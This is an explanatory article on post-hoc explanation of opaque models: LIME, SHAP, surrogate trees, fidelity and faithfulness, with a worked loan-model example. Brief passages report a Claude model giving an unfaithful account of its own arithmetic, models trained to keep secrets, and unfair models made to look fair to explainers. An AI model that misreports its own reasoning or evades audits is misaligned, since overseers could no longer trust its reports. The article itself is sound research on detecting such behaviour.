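# Explaining opaque models after the fact: surrogate models, trained explainers and similar cases

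## What after-the-fact explanations are and how they are judged

An after-the-fact explanation is an account of an AI model's output that is made after the model's training and comes from something other than the computation that produced the output. Researchers usually call it a post-hoc explanation. For example, when a lender's model declines an applicant or a hospital's model labels a scan malignant, a second system supplies a reason. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (Zia and Malik, 2026) describes the explanation as a layer around a finished model, which stays unchanged. The model being explained is the target model, and the added system is the explainer.

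People ask for explanations when a good test score is not enough to show whether they can rely on a model. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, those patients would have lost the treatment that kept their risk low. The model's accuracy on past records did not reveal this problem.

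### Opaque models and readable ones

An opaque model, or black box, is one whose workings a person cannot follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, writes that a model may be opaque because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. Publishing a secret model is enough to make it readable if the model is simple, but helps much less if it is a large neural network. Anthropic has every number inside its Claude language models, yet wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do".

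A person can read some models directly. Lipton's strictest test is that a person should be able to work through every calculation from the input and the model's parameters in a reasonable time. A looser test requires only that each part have a plain meaning, as when one branch of a decision tree covers all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. In a technical report that Lipton cites, the credit-scoring company FICO gave interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and turns the sum into a probability. Rudin presents a model that predicts re-arrest from three if-then rules about age and past crimes, and argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on models like this instead of on explained black boxes.

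A model's type does not guarantee that people can read it. Lipton points out that a linear model with a great many features, or a very deep tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Researchers who compare readable models therefore control their size. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, caps the depth of its decision trees and searches for short formulas. Individual weights can also mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has features for old age and infancy.

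No model that a person could step through by hand can hold a conversation or write a working program. When a task requires an opaque model, post-hoc explanations are attractive because they leave the target model unchanged and so don't reduce its performance.

### What the reader receives

Some explainers give the reader a surrogate, a small imitation of the target model to study in place of the original. To make one, a developer runs many inputs through the target, records the outputs, and fits a simple model, such as a short list of rules, to the input-output pairs. Rudin treats surrogates as the most common meaning of "explanation" in the field. LIME, a widely used method from 2016, fits its surrogate around one decision at a time.

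Other explainers return the input with its important features marked, or a written reason. Developers often train a separate model for this, using explanations that people have given. Lipton describes a system by Krening and colleagues in which one model chose actions and another explained the strategy in words. The developers trained the second model to reproduce human players' explanations, so its sentences could sound right without describing how the first model chose. The natural language autoencoder, a design from 2026, instead scores a text by how well another model can rebuild the target model's internal state from it.

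An explanation can also give the reader comparable cases to weigh against the present one. These can be past cases that resemble it, a similar case with a different outcome, or training examples that influenced the output. Lipton gives the example of a tumour that a model classes as malignant because it lies close to other malignant tumours in the model's internal representation. A program finds such neighbours by computing the network's internal numbers for the new case and for every stored case, then returning the stored cases whose numbers are closest to the new one's. Doctors argue in a similar way when they cite case studies to support a treatment.

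Researchers also sort these methods in other ways. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) lists feature-attribution scores (a number for how much each input feature contributed), counterfactuals (changes that would have altered the outcome), examples and surrogates. Zia and Malik sort by technique, separating methods that alter the input and watch the output from methods that trace the output's sensitivity back through the network. Sorting by what the reader receives is coarser, and some methods fall into more than one category. LIME, for example, fits a small model, but its users mostly see a list of features with weights.

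### One decision or the whole model, outputs or activations

*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti et al., 2018) treats global and local explanation as separate problems. A global explanation covers the model's whole logic, perhaps as a complete decision tree. A local explanation covers a single outcome, for which one path through a tree may be enough. When a lender uses a model to assess applications, a declined applicant wants a local explanation of one decision, while a regulator may want a global explanation of how the model treats applicants in general.

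An explanation can be accurate locally without being accurate globally. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) observe in *Why Should I Trust You?*, which introduced LIME, that a feature can matter a great deal across all inputs and very little near a particular one, or the reverse. A collection of good local explanations can therefore give a reader the wrong idea of the whole model.

Explainers also differ in how much access to the target they need. Many only submit inputs and record the target's outputs. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) calls a method model-agnostic if it works on any black box, and model-specific if it depends on one type of model. A method that needs only outputs is usually model-agnostic, and an outside auditor can use it through an ordinary query interface. Other explainers need the target's activations, so the developer generally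 has to run the explainer or release the model.

An activation is a record of a neural network's internal state partway through a computation. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it has a long list of numbers for each token, and the next layer computes new lists from these. An activation is the list for one token position at one layer. It can be written as a vector h in ℝᵈ, where d is the length of the list. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations as the numbers between the words that go in and the words that come out. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) write in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that these vectors hold rich information about the model's computation but are opaque to humans in their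 raw form.

Methods that read a model's activations sometimes do worse than methods that use only its outputs. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to answer questions about another model's activations, taken from stated layers and token positions. They tested it on models that other researchers had trained to keep a secret, such as a word the model would hint at but never state. The trained explainer matched or beat the best output-only method on two of three such tasks. On the third, it did worse than the simple output-only method of giving the model an opening like "The secret is" and letting it complete the text.

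### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

A reader can judge an explanation by how well it matches the model's outputs, whether it describes what produced them, or how convincing it sounds. An explanation that does well on one of these criteria may not do well on the others.

Fidelity is the degree to which a surrogate's outputs agree with the target model's on a stated set of inputs. For a target f that sorts inputs into classes, a surrogate g and a set of inputs S, the usual measure is a simple proportion:

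fidelity = (number of inputs x in S for which g(x) = f(x)) ÷ (number of inputs in S)

The result depends on S, since a surrogate may agree with its target on ordinary applicants but not on unusual ones. Fidelity also differs from accuracy, which compares an output with the true answer. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) measures the two separately. A surrogate that reproduces its target's mistakes gains fidelity but loses accuracy.

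In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people.

An addition problem shows how plausibility, fidelity and faithfulness differ. Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's earlier language models, adds 36 and 59. They found that one path computes a rough total while a parallel path computes the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. That explanation is plausible. Treated as a procedure, it also has perfect fidelity on this input, because it gives 95 too. But it is not faithful, because the researchers found the model using a different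 procedure. Anthropic reports that its tracing captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

A surrogate with high fidelity over thousands of inputs can also misdescribe how the model makes its predictions. Rudin notes that a rule based on race could reproduce the predictions of a model that uses only age and criminal history, because the features are correlated. A defendant given that rule as an explanation would be wrongly told that the model uses race.

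Researchers can measure fidelity by counting and plausibility by asking people, but neither method works for faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also don't accept better human performance as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine an explainer that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

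Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, and Jacovi and Goldberg find three assumptions behind the tests:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. On this assumption, low fidelity counts against a surrogate, and so does a method that explains two identically behaving models differently.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation that changes sharply after a trivial change to the input, while the output stays put, then looks suspect.
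- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. A tester can then delete the words an explanation marks as important and check whether the output changes.

None of the three assumptions holds in general. The sum above is a counterexample to the assumption about identical predictions, since the school method and the model's own paths reach the same answer in different ways. The tests are still useful for catching bad explanations, but passing one is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results vary between tasks and models. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, extend the objection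 to newer methods. They argue that a text that lets another model rebuild an activation has enough information to identify that activation, but may still describe its role wrongly.

Perfect faithfulness is probably the wrong standard for an explanation. An explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out, and Rudin observes that a completely faithful one would be the original model. Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, so that a method might be faithful enough for one task or region of inputs but not for another. Some authors use "fidelity" for what Jacovi and Goldberg call "faithfulness", and the LIME paper uses both "local fidelity" and "locally faithful" in a single passage.

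### A loan model small enough to check

Suppose a lender's model uses three yes/no features of each applicant, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Feature A is a stable income, B is low debt, and C is a long credit history. The model computes

score = 0.1 + 0.5·A·B + 0.2·C

and the lender approves every applicant who scores 0.5 or more. Three yes/no features allow eight different applicants.

| Applicant | A: stable income | B: low debt | C: long credit history | Score | Outcome |
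|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | 0.1 | declined |
| 2 | no | no | yes | 0.3 | declined |
| 3 | no | yes | no | 0.1 | declined |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | 0.3 | declined |
| 5 | yes | no | no | 0.1 | declined |
| 6 | yes | no | yes | 0.3 | declined |
| 7 | yes | yes | no | 0.6 | approved |
| 8 | yes | yes | yes | 0.8 | approved |

A and B affect the score only together. The product A·B is 1 when both answers are yes and 0 otherwise, so a stable income adds 0.5 to the score of an applicant with low debt and nothing to the score of an applicant without it. Likewise, low debt adds 0.5 only if the applicant has a stable income. A long credit history adds 0.2 whatever the other answers are. No single number can describe how much a stable income adds to this model's score, so a test that assumes independent contributions is wrong about this model.

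The formula is short enough to pass Lipton's strictest test, so it is not opaque. It is a convenient stand-in for an opaque model because anyone can check an explanation against the formula. An explainer with access only to outputs would have to work from the scores or outcomes of the applicants it submitted, without seeing the formula.

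## Local surrogates: a simple model fitted around one decision

Someone who can only submit applicants to the lender's model and see the scores can still explain one decision. They can change the applicant's details, record how the score changes, and fit a local surrogate to the results. The surrogate's weights serve as the explanation. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) works this way.

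### How LIME builds an explanation

LIME first translates the input into features that a person can understand. The target model may use raw pixel values or long lists of numbers that stand for words, which would mean little in an explanation. For a text, LIME records which words are present as a list of ones and zeros. For an image, it divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, called super-pixels, and records which patches are visible. The original input is x, and the readable version is x′.

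Next, LIME perturbs x′ repeatedly, each time keeping a random selection of its 1s and setting the rest to zero, which deletes some words or greys out some patches. It turns each altered list z′ back into an ordinary input z and submits that to the target model. The surrogate will have to match the target's output f(z), which is usually the probability of the class in question.

Perturbations close to the original should count for more than distant ones, so LIME gives each a weight:

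π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is a distance between the two inputs, and the number σ, called the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. A small σ makes the surrogate attend only to near-copies of x. LIME then measures how badly a candidate surrogate g fits by adding up its weighted squared errors:

L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The explanation is the surrogate that makes the following sum as small as possible, where Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity:

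L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, g is a linear model, and Ω(g) is zero if g uses at most K features and infinite if it uses more, so the reader never sees more than K weights. Searching every set of K features would take too long, so LIME first picks K of them with lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak weights to zero, and then sets their weights by ordinary least squares. In 2016, with 5,000 perturbations, a laptop took less than three seconds to explain one prediction of a forest of 1,000 decision trees. Explaining one prediction of Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes, because running the target takes up nearly all the time.

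One of the paper's examples is a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and gets 94% of held-out posts right. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a pattern specific to this collection that would not hold in new text, and this could not be seen from its test score. The paper also reports experiments in which people used such explanations to choose between classifiers.

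"Why Should I Trust You?" describes two limits of LIME. First, the readable features may be unable to express what the target responds to. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", hiding patches of a photograph will not reveal that the sepia tone is the reason. Second, if the target is highly nonlinear even close to x, no linear surrogate will fit it well. The paper suggests estimating the quality of the fit on the perturbations and showing that estimate to the user.

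### Shapley values and Kernel SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, approached the same task as a problem of fair division. Game theorists use the Shapley value to divide a team's winnings among its players, and here the players are features and the winnings are the model's output. Start from a baseline output, for which the model knows none of the features. Add the features one at a time, and credit each with the change in output when it joins. If features interact, the credit depends on the order, so average over every possible order. For feature i this gives

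φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of features that leaves out i. M is the number of features, |S| is the size of S, and f(S) is the output when the model is given only the features in S. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Applicant 8 in the loan example has a stable income, low debt and a long credit history, and scores 0.8. The baseline is applicant 1, who has none of these and scores 0.1. A stable income adds 0.5 if low debt is already present and nothing if it is not. Low debt comes before income in half of the six orders, so income's Shapley value is 0.25. Low debt gets 0.25 by the same reasoning, and credit history adds 0.2 in every order. The three values add up to 0.7, the difference between the two applicants' scores.

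That exact sum, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy, is one of three properties they require of an explanation that gives each feature one number. The second is that a feature absent from the input receives zero. The third is that a feature's number must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features. Lundberg and Lee show that only Shapley values satisfy all three. Their proof assumes a fixed way of making a feature "unknown", and different ways give different Shapley values.

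LIME also gives each feature one number, but its weights come from a rule of thumb, so its answers generally break at least one of these properties. Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights would make the same kind of regression return Shapley values. The method that uses them is Kernel SHAP. It drops the complexity penalty, keeps the squared error, and weights each perturbation by

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ]

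where k is the number of features that the perturbation keeps and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. When k is 0 or M, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite. In practice this means that the surrogate must match the target exactly at the baseline and at the input itself, and the software imposes both as constraints. With three features, the other six combinations all weigh 1/3. A regression that must start at 0.1 for applicant 1 and reach 0.8 for applicant 8 then gives 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2, as the averaging over orders did.

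With more features, Kernel SHAP's weights look nothing like LIME's. If there are ten, a perturbation that keeps one feature or nine gets 70 times the weight of one that keeps five. Nearly empty inputs count as much as near-copies of the original, so Kernel SHAP has no neighbourhood in the ordinary sense. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) leave it out of a comparison of local surrogates for a related reason, which is that its regression was designed to compute Shapley values and not to predict what the target does nearby.

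The number of feature combinations doubles with every added feature and passes a billion at thirty, so Kernel SHAP uses a sample of them. Some developers instead train a network to output Shapley values directly. Most models also cannot accept missing values, so to compute f(S), the explainer has to fill in the unknown features, typically with values from other records. The usual shortcut treats the features as independent.

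### How much did the income matter?

The loan model shows how much these choices affect the answer. Suppose an explainer queries all eight applicants and fits a linear surrogate to their scores with equal weights. The result is

score ≈ −0.025 + 0.25·A + 0.25·B + 0.2·C

For applicant 8 the surrogate predicts 0.675, but the model's score is 0.8. The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. It is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for a surrogate no better than always guessing the average, and negative for a worse one. This surrogate's R² is about 0.73. If the reader can take in only two features, the surrogate drops credit history and R² falls to about 0.55.

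Now suppose the explainer uses only applicant 8 and the three applicants who differ from them in one answer. Those four scores are 0.8, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, and the surrogate becomes

score ≈ −0.4 + 0.5·A + 0.5·B + 0.2·C

This surrogate matches all four scores exactly, but it gives applicant 1 a score of −0.4 where the model gives 0.1, and its R² over all eight applicants is about −0.10. It still puts all eight on the correct side of the lender's 0.5 threshold, while the equal-weight surrogate wrongly declines applicant 7 with a score of 0.475. Which surrogate has the higher fidelity depends on whether we compare scores or outcomes, and on which applicants we include.

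LIME's distance weights give results between these two. If the squared distance is the number of changed answers, income's weight in this example is 0.5 / (1 + exp(−1/σ²)), which rises from 0.25 towards 0.5 as the kernel width σ shrinks. Shapley values change with the baseline rather than the kernel width.

| Comparison used to explain applicant 8 | Stable income | Low debt | Long credit history |
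|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, all eight applicants, equal weights | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Surrogate, all eight, LIME's weights with σ = 1.3 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.2 |
| Surrogate, applicant 8 and the three one-change neighbours | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Shapley values against applicant 1 (none of the three) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Shapley values against applicant 3 (low debt only) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Shapley values against the average of all eight | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.1 |

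All of these rows are correct. If applicant 8 lost their stable income but nothing else changed, the score would fall by 0.5. Across all the applicants, those with a stable income score 0.25 higher on average. Because income and debt act together, any single number for income depends on an assumption about debt, which comes from the neighbourhood or the baseline. "How much did income matter?" has no single answer until someone specifies that assumption, and a bar chart of feature weights usually doesn't show which assumption the explainer used.

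The equal-weight surrogate matches the Shapley values against applicant 1 because the only interaction in this small example involves two features. If an effect appeared only when three features were all present, each feature's coefficient in the equal-weight regression would be a quarter of the effect, and its Shapley value would be a third.

### Good on average, poor at the input

A surrogate can agree with its target over most of a neighbourhood and still fail at the decision it is supposed to explain. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, tested this with a small neural network that separates two interlocking crescents of points. Burger picked 50 inputs where the network was almost undecided, generated thousands of random perturbations around each, and fitted a logistic surrogate, a linear model that outputs a probability. The average squared disagreement with the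 network was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood and 0.1094 close to the explained input, equivalent to typical misses of about 23 and 33 percentage points.

The overall figure looks better because it is an average over the whole neighbourhood, and 78.3% of the perturbations landed in the outermost zone, where the surrogate did well. Only 4.3% landed in the innermost zone.

Burger also proposes a score that compares the surrogate with a simple alternative. If D(g) is the surrogate's average squared disagreement with the target and D(r) is that of a reference predictor r, then

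Target-Model Skill = 1 − D(g) / D(r)

A skill score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the surrogate does no better than the reference. Burger's reference always gives the target's average probability, so the score is similar to R². Skill was 0.742 over the whole neighbourhood and 0.258 near the explained input. The experiment is a hard test because a network changes its output fastest where it is undecided, and results on two-dimensional crescents may not carry over to loan records. But borderline decisions are also the ones people are most likely to question.

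In September 2026, Koriche and colleagues found a similar fault in realistic data. They trained neural networks on 16 public datasets, chose ten inputs from each, and asked LIME for five-feature explanations. A surrogate should at least match the target's output at the input it explains. LIME's surrogates failed to do so in all 160 cases, as the equal-weight loan surrogate does when it gives applicant 8 a score of 0.675. Each dataset's average miss ranged from 0.026 to 0.783. In the classification tasks, where the two classes are −1 and +1, seven of the 80 misses exceeded 1, large enough to put the surrogate's output on the other class's side of zero.

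They also measured relevance error, their term for how much the target's output varies among inputs that the explanation does not distinguish from the one explained. Suppose an explanation of applicant 8's approval names only a stable income and low debt. Only applicants 7 and 8 have both, and the model approves both, so the error is zero. If the explanation named income and credit history instead, the matching applicants would be 6 and 8. The model declines applicant 6, so the error would be above zero.

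On this measure, LIME did worse on 15 of the 16 datasets than surrogates that have to match the target at the input, and it tied on the last. Its error was 1.3 times as large at the median, and on a credit-approval dataset it was 0.043, compared with 0.007 for the matching surrogates. Yet LIME's average fidelity over the neighbourhood was often better. Koriche and colleagues conclude that a surrogate with good average fidelity can still fail on the cases its reader will apply it to.

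### Perturbations that could not exist

A surrogate learns only from the inputs that the explainer generates, and many of these may be impossible. Burger took five numerical features from a census dataset (age, years of education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly hours) and perturbed 250 people's records by adding random noise from a bell curve. About 73% of the new records broke a physical constraint. Most of these had a negative capital gain or loss, which the dataset does not allow. Most people have zero for both, and noise pushes each below zero half the time, so at least one turns negative in three cases out of four. Noise that preserved the correlations between features gave a similar rate, 73.2%. When Burger instead drew from the 150 most similar real records, none of the results broke a constraint.

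The 73% figure is specific to that kind of noise on those features, and LIME's own generator can do much better. On a different set of six features, four of them categories such as occupation, only 0.2% of its perturbations were physically impossible. However, a detector of unusual records still flagged 36% of the perturbations, compared with 10% of real records it had not seen.

Correlated features cause a subtler problem. In a breast-cancer dataset, the radius and perimeter of a cell nucleus are almost perfectly correlated. When Burger varied them independently, two thirds of the perturbations fell where real cases are rare, compared with 12% when the noise preserved the correlation. Kernel SHAP has the same problem when it uses the shortcut of assuming that features are independent. A surrogate fitted to such inputs describes how the target model treats unrealistic cells, on which it may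 behave erratically because its training data didn't cover them.

Using unrealistic perturbations is a fault only if the explanation is meant to describe realistic cases. An engineer who wants to know how a model reacts to corrupted data might choose strange perturbations on purpose. The reader needs to know which kind of explanation they have received.

### Changing the sample or the method

Because LIME's perturbations are random, running it twice on the same input can give different weights. Burger measured this with LIME's fitting procedure and perturbations from real census records. A fresh draw from the same pool of records changed the top-ranked feature in 8% of cases. Shuffling each feature separately, which breaks the links between them, changed it in 20%. The average disagreement with the target was almost the same, at 0.0064 for the original sample and 0.0066 after the shuffle,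 so a fidelity score would not have shown that the explanation had changed.

Different explanation methods disagree more than repeated runs of one method. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such tools at work. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. They minded when two methods named different top features, ranked them differently, or gave the same feature opposite signs, but not when the raw numbers differed, since LIME and SHAP measure different things. One recalled that a bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

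Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods that trace the output's sensitivity back through the network. Their simplest measure is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and a stricter one also requires the features to have the same rank. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. For a neural network that rated defendants' risk of reoffending from seven features, ten of the 15 pairs ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants. On images, however, where both methods scored the same super-pixels, LIME and Kernel SHAP shared 95% of their top features.

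Some of this conflict is harmless. The rows of the loan table give low debt weights ranging from 0 to 0.5, and each is correct for its own comparison. But an explanation based on a bad fit or impossible inputs will also disagree with the others, and the weights alone do not show which kind of disagreement it is. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations, 86% of the responses either used an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or admitted to having no way to decide.

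*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes training the target model so that explainers disagree less about it. This gives up an advantage of post-hoc explanation, since the developer must change the target model. It also doesn't guarantee that the explanations are correct, because two explainers can agree and both be wrong. Earlier work that Krishna and colleagues review shows that an unfair model can be made to look fair to explainers of this kind, so an auditor cannot treat an explanation that shows no bias as proof that a model is fair.

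### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

Much of LIME's problems come from sampling too widely. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, point out that LIME's default kernel width, three quarters of the square root of the number of features, is too wide to count as local. On a breast-cancer dataset with 32 features, LIME's explanations of a neural network's probabilities, which range from 0 to 1, had a typical error of 0.985 at the default width and 0.219 at a width of 0.1.

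HF-LIME draws its perturbations from a small ball around the input and replaces LIME's linear surrogate with a piecewise linear one. Across five datasets and three types of target model, its error was 64.8% lower than LIME's on average. LEMON, an older method that changes only the sampling, had already cut the error by 47%, so better sampling probably accounts for most of the gain. The test inputs came from the same small ball that HF-LIME trains on, which favours it over LIME, although a method that claims to be local should do well there.

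In *ABLE*, Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025) sample around the nearest point where the target's decision changes. They add a little noise to copies of the input, alter each noisy copy just enough to flip the target's decision, and then alter it just enough to flip the decision back. Each resulting pair straddles the decision boundary, and they fit a logistic surrogate to separate the two sides. Across 18 neural networks, the best version reached an average R² of 0.906, against 0.502 for LIME. Its lists of top features were also slightly more stable when the input changed a little.

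Khadka and colleagues scored each method on perturbations from its own neighbourhood, so the two averages describe different sets of inputs, which weakens the comparison. Three of the four versions also need access to the target's internals, and the one that needs only outputs averaged 0.831. For an applicant far above the threshold, the method describes what separates approval from refusal at the nearest point of the boundary, which may differ from what moves that applicant's score.

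A more flexible surrogate can follow a nonlinear target. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) lists 13 earlier variants of LIME, most of which keep a linear surrogate. The paper instead uses a decision tree with softened splits, so its output changes gradually at each branch. Compared with the linear surrogate, the soft tree raised R² on seven of the eight datasets, including one of California house prices, where it rose from 0.297 to 0.960. On the eighth dataset, R² fell from 0.865 to 0.713.

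However, the soft tree's explanations were less stable than the linear surrogate's. On images of handwritten digits, the similarity between explanations from repeated runs fell from 0.980 to 0.816. The linear surrogate's R² there was only 0.243, so it gave nearly the same poor description every time. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that some variation between runs raises the chance of finding a more faithful explanation. That helps a researcher who can compare many runs, but a declined applicant who receives one explanation can't tell which run it came from. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos did not test whether people can read a soft tree as easily as a short list of weights.

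Koriche and colleagues keep the linear surrogate but require it to equal the target's output at the explained input and to use no more than k features. Kernel SHAP satisfies the first rule but assigns a number to every feature, and if some are dropped, the rest no longer add up exactly to the output. Finding the best surrogate under both rules is a hard search problem, but an exact solver did it within two minutes for every dataset with up to 69 yes/no features. An approximate method took about a tenth of a second at every size and did almost equally well. The rules reduce average fidelity. On a cancer-drug dataset with 1,652 yes/no features, the average squared error over the neighbourhood was twice LIME's. This is a reasonable trade-off for a reader who wants an account of one decision, because the relevance error, which covers the cases the explanation actually describes, is lower.

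These repairs cannot be ranked against one another because they use different targets, neighbourhoods and measures of error. They also all still require a choice of comparison. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends that anyone presenting a local surrogate define the neighbourhood, report how they generated the perturbations, and check the fit within that neighbourhood. In the loan example, that would mean stating beside the figure of 0.25 or 0.5 whom the explainer compared the applicant with.

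## Global surrogates: copying a whole model into rules or a tree

A regulator who wants a global explanation of the lender's model needs a surrogate that imitates the model on all inputs, not just those near one decision. The surrogate is usually a decision tree or a short list of if-then rules.

The developer labels a set of inputs, such as past applications, with the target's outputs and fits a readable model to them. What happened in the world, such as who repaid, plays no part. As in LIME, the fit trades agreement against size. *Context-Adaptive Inference* writes this trade-off as a sum to minimise, which for a target f and a surrogate g amounts to

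(share of inputs on which g(x) ≠ f(x)) + λ · size(g)

The size might be the number of splits in a tree, and λ sets how much disagreement the developer will accept to remove one split. Finally, the developer measures fidelity on fresh inputs, because a large tree can memorise the inputs used to fit it.

### Copying the loan model

The loan model has only eight possible applicants, so anyone can check a surrogate against all of them. A tree that approves everyone with a stable income and declines everyone else agrees with the model on six of the eight. It wrongly approves applicants 5 and 6, who have a stable income but not low debt. Adding a split on low debt makes the tree agree with the model on all eight.

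A surrogate that declined everyone would also score six out of eight, because the model approves only two applicants. Breaking the score down by leaf, meaning each end point of the tree, shows where the surrogate is less reliable. State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) do this in *REASONX*, a tool for querying decision trees. In the one-split tree, the leaf for applicants without a stable income matches the model on all four applicants, and the other leaf matches it on two of four.

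The two-split tree has perfect fidelity, yet it leaves out credit history, which moves the model's score by 0.2. At a threshold of 0.5, that 0.2 never changes a decision. If the lender raised the threshold to 0.7, the model would decline applicant 7 for lacking a long credit history, but the old tree would still approve them. Perfect agreement on decisions therefore doesn't show which features the model uses. It also doesn't show how the model combines them, since a tree that splits on debt first and income second matches all eight decisions too.

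To compare fidelity with accuracy about the world, suppose that everyone with a stable income would repay and nobody else would.

| Surrogate | Agrees with the model | Right about repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Decline everyone | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Split on income | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Split on income, then debt | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Split on debt, then income | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The one-split tree would be the better lending policy and the worse description of the lender's model.

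### TREPAN and tree extraction

The choice of inputs matters as much as the choice of tree. If the lender's records contained only applicants 1, 2, 7 and 8, a stable income and low debt would always go together, and a single split on either one would have perfect fidelity on those records. Growing a tree makes such gaps worse, because each split leaves fewer records in each branch. One dataset in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) covers 303 heart-disease patients, so after three levels of even splits each branch would hold fewer than 40.

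As a decision tree grows, fewer training records are left for choosing each new split. When the tree is fitted to a model, this shortage can be addressed by generating more inputs and having the model label them. Craven and Shavlik's method, TREPAN, uses at least 1,000 cases to choose each split. If too few training records satisfy the conditions on the path so far, it generates extra cases that do, drawing each feature's value from the range in the training data, and uses the network to label them.

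TREPAN also has a rule for where to grow the tree next. For each leaf it computes

reach × (1 − fidelity)

Reach is the share of inputs that arrive at a leaf, and fidelity is the share of those inputs on which the tree agrees with the network. A leaf's score is its reach multiplied by one minus its fidelity. A leaf that 20% of inputs reach, with 70% agreement, scores 0.06, so it is split before a leaf that 5% of inputs reach with 50% agreement, which scores 0.025. A single split can test several conditions at once, such as "at least two of these three". A branch stops growing when nearly all its cases belong to one class, and the whole tree stops growing at 15 splits.

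On four datasets, the trees agreed with their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases and had 9 to 12 splits on average. The networks had at most one hidden layer of 40 units, so these figures are weak evidence of how well a small tree would match a modern network.

Because TREPAN draws each feature's value separately, it can produce combinations that never occur, as LIME's perturbations can. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, instead describe the training data as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters and draw from those, which preserves some links between features. They prove that, with enough samples, their tree converges on the one the same split-by-split procedure would grow from unlimited data. This removes sampling error, but the tree may still be a poor copy if no tree of the permitted size can match the target.

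They measured fidelity mostly with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the tree finds most cases of a class and is usually right when it predicts that class. For a random forest trained on breast-cancer records, a tree of 31 nodes scored 0.957, against 0.945 for CART, a standard algorithm that used only the existing records. The gap was wider on a prostate-cancer dataset with 97 patients, where the scores were 0.900 and 0.818. The tree copied the forest well there, but the forest itself scored only 0.749 on the patients' true outcomes.

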